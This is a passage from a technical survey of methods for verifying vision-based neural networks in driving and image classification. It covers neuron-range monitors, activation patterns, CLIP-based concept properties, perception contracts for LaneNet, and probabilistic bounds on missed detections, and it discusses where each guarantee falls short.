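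The recorded ranges, 0 to 1 for a and 0.1 to 0.9 for b, form a box that includes the point a = 0, b = 0.9, where the formula gives −4°, a turn to the left. The proof therefore fails, even though the two neurons rise and fall together on every image and never come near that point. The difference a − b stays between −0.1 and 0.1, and recording this range as well removes four fifths of the box. In the remaining region, the steering is always between 4° and 6° to the right.

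Cheng and colleagues encountered this problem and, in some cases, also recorded the difference between each neuron's value and that of the next neuron in the layer. The monitor then has to check these differences too, which takes little computation. However, only 511 of the 130,816 possible pairs in a layer of 512 neurons are neighbours, and the order of the neurons is often arbitrary. Two neurons that always vary together but are not adjacent may still take impossible combinations of values.

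### What the proof covered on Audi's network

The recorded images came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and lanes. Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right bend, as long as the monitor raises no warning and the recogniser is correct. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead there. They suspect the proof failed because of a limitation of the network, though a recorded set that is still too loose could also be the cause.

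The assumption about the recogniser is the weaker of the two, because nothing checks it in use. If the recogniser misses a bend, the proof does not apply to that image. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that an image shows a bend and the recogniser misses it, and state that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. Because γ is a share of all images, a small γ can still mean that the recogniser misses many of the bends. If 5% of images show a right bend and γ is 1%, it misses a fifth of them.

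Cheng and colleagues could hardly train a recogniser for some conditions. For "there is traffic in the adjacent lane", it did little better than chance. They explain that a network discards information it does not need for its output, so little of it is left in the late layers. An earlier layer may retain more, but then the verifier has more layers to analyse. A network that has discarded information about neighbouring traffic also cannot take that traffic into account when steering, and they expect that a counterexample could be found in such cases.

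### Patterns of active neurons

Geng and colleagues' activation patterns record only whether each neuron is on or off, but they cover all the hidden layers. For each digit, the pattern requires a neuron to be on if it is on for at least a share δ of the training images, and off if it is on for at most 1 − δ. The other neurons can be on or off. Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images match it. The table shows Geng and colleagues' counts on the 10,000 MNIST test images, summed over the ten digits.

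| δ | Images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 8% | 0 |

Geng and colleagues used δ = 0.99 to prove that no input matching the pattern for 1 can receive another label. At this setting, they also proved that no input can match the patterns of two different digits. At δ = 1, they could construct inputs that match both patterns for any pair of digits. The verifier had to analyse the whole network for these proofs, and the networks were small, with four or six layers of 256 neurons.

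They also combined patterns with local robustness. For seven MNIST images with known adversarial examples, they required the label to stay the same only for nearby images that match the pattern. With δ = 0.99, the verifier proved this for all seven when each pixel could change by up to 0.05, and for six when it could change by up to 0.3. The adversarial examples still exist and the pattern only excludes them from the property, so the network is no more robust than before. The result becomes useful if a monitor rejects images that don't match the pattern. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) cites work by Lukina and colleagues that uses activation patterns this way to detect unfamiliar kinds of input while a network is running.

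For a CIFAR-10 convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs, no usable pattern existed at δ = 1. At δ = 0.9, the combined property held for three of seven images when pixels could change by up to 0.12, though the verifier checked only one wrong label for each image. Patterns this strict match few MNIST test images, so the CIFAR-10 proofs may also apply to few real photographs.

### Stating properties in words

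Cheng and colleagues need labelled images for every condition. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) instead takes the conditions from CLIP, a vision-language model. It averages CLIP's embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" to get a direction for the concept "metallic". The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between that concept's direction and the image's embedding. A property can then require that whenever the network predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" is stronger in the image than the concept "ears".

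The network under verification was a ResNet18 with 96.7% accuracy on RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes. To avoid analysing CLIP's image encoder, Mangal and colleagues fitted a linear map that turns the ResNet's 512 features w into an approximate CLIP embedding z = Mw + d. Concept 1 is then stronger than concept 2 exactly when

z · (q₁/‖q₁‖ − q₂/‖q₂‖) > 0.

The proof includes only the ResNet's last layer. Both that layer and this condition are linear in w, so a solver needed at most a few seconds per property.

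The main difficulty was choosing the set of features. Mangal and colleagues recorded the range of each feature over the images that the ResNet assigns to a class, which again gives a box. They show results for trucks and cars, and the solver found violations for both. The violations became smaller when they used only correctly classified images, and smaller still when they split the images into groups with similar neuron patterns. All the properties held in two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes, but each of these boxes contained a single point. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions and attribute many of the violations to noise in the boxes, which is the same excess as in the two-neuron example.

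Even a successful proof would show less than its wording suggests, because the map explains about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings and can pass on the ResNet's mistakes. In one example, the ResNet classified a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the original photograph correctly, but its classifier also predicted "ship" when given the ResNet's mapped features. A property that compares the prediction with the concepts could therefore hold on a misclassified image, because both come from the same features. Mangal and colleagues checked the concepts only statistically, by testing how often the expected comparisons hold on test images of each class.

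### Bounding the error instead of the image

The controller receives the network's estimate of the car's position, not the image itself. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), Hsieh, Li and colleagues therefore replace the camera and the network with a bound on that estimate. They tested this on a simulated electric car that follows its lane using LaneNet, a network which takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels. The method can handle a network this large because it only runs the network and never analyses its layers.

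The car's state is its distance from the lane centre and its heading. Hsieh and colleagues divided the states within 1.2 metres and 15° of the centre into 40, 80 or 160 cells and did the following for each.

1. Collect at least 300 simulated images on roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. Fit a linear formula that predicts LaneNet's average estimate from the true state z*. This gives a centre, A·z* + b, which includes any systematic bias.
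2. Compute the largest radius r for which no estimate within r of the centre makes the controller increase the car's tracking error, a combined measure of distance and heading.
3. Run LaneNet on test images and count how many of its estimates fall within r of the centre. This share is the precision of the bound.

The samples determine the centre, and the safety requirement determines the radius. The bound sets how wrong the estimate may be, and only step 3 measures whether LaneNet stays within it. If every estimate stays inside the bound, the tracking error never grows and the car stays in its lane. Hsieh and colleagues also checked this on the controller's C code with CBMC, a program verifier.

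A simplified example of a car shows that the method fails near the centre. Suppose the car is d metres to the right of the centre, and each step moves it left by half the estimated distance e. Its new distance is |d − e/2|, which is no larger than d when e is between 0 and 4d. If the network's average estimate is 1.1d, the nearest unsafe estimates are just below 0, so the radius is 1.1d. An estimate can therefore differ from the average by up to 1.1 metres when the car is one metre from the centre, by 5.5 centimetres when it is 5 centimetres away, and not at all when it is at the centre.

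Hsieh and colleagues found this pattern with LaneNet, where precision was above 90% in some cells but close to zero around the lane centre. Smaller cells helped, because the worst state in a cell sets the radius for the whole cell. Testing only on two-lane roads also helped. In an earlier version of the study, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) tried three definitions of tracking error. The failing region changed shape with the definition, which suggests that the requirement, rather than LaneNet, causes the failure. Results were much the same for a robot that drives between rows of crops.

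The proof does not apply to the real system where LaneNet's estimates fall outside the bound. Hsieh and colleagues consider this unimportant near the centre of the lane, because a car there is safe. The car is safe at that moment, but the argument that the error never grows still has a gap there. Closing the gap would require a further proof, for example that a car leaving the central region always enters cells where the bound holds.

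High precision is not a probability of safety either, as they point out. With 90% precision and independent errors, the chance that 100 consecutive estimates all stay inside the bound is about one in 40,000. An estimate outside the bound need not cause an accident, but the proof no longer rules one out.

Mitra and colleagues, who call such a bound a perception contract, explain that it is also hard to monitor because checking an estimate against it requires the true position, which the car does not know. One workaround is to compute which true states could have produced the current estimate. Cheng's monitor avoids the problem because it needs only the neuron values. Contracts can also help set the operational design domain. In work on automated landing that Mitra and colleagues describe, a program starts with a wide range of lighting and sun angles and shrinks it until a contract fits the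 data and guarantees safety. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023) shows how to learn contracts from a finite set of images, again for a lane-following car and a crop robot.

### Probabilities of a missed obstacle

A fixed bound suits an estimate that is always slightly wrong, but an object detector may miss an obstacle completely. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, bound the probability of detection instead. In their CARLA simulation, a car brakes when the detector YOLO11 reports a stationary vehicle.

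They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and count how often YOLO11 detects the vehicle in each. If it succeeds in 90 of 100 images, a 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 82% to 95%. Having 95% confidence in 20 bins at once requires 99.75% confidence in each, which widens the intervals. The rate also changes within a bin, so they fit a smooth curve to all the data and widen each interval on both sides by the amount the curve changes across that bin. A probabilistic model checker then computes the lowest and highest collision probabilities that these intervals allow.

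The detection data came from 181,000 simulated images. As a check, Cleaveland and colleagues ran the braking system 500 times from 50 metres at 20 metres per second, and it crashed 330 times. The 95% confidence interval for the true collision rate was 62% to 70%, and their computed range contained it for every bin width they tried. An earlier method without confidence intervals never produced a range that contained the true rate. Without the extra widening, their method worked only for small bins.

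The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve captures how much the detection rate varies within a bin. The assumption is supported by experiments but not proved. The model also assumes that each detection depends only on the car's state, and not on earlier detections. But a detector that misses a vehicle in one frame because of glare will probably miss it in the next, and a run of misses is more dangerous than the same number spread out. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* likewise redraws the conditions at each moment from an unknown distribution, whereas Hsieh and colleagues keep them fixed throughout a drive. Keeping conditions fixed is more realistic for road markings or the time of day, while redrawing them is more realistic for sensor noise.
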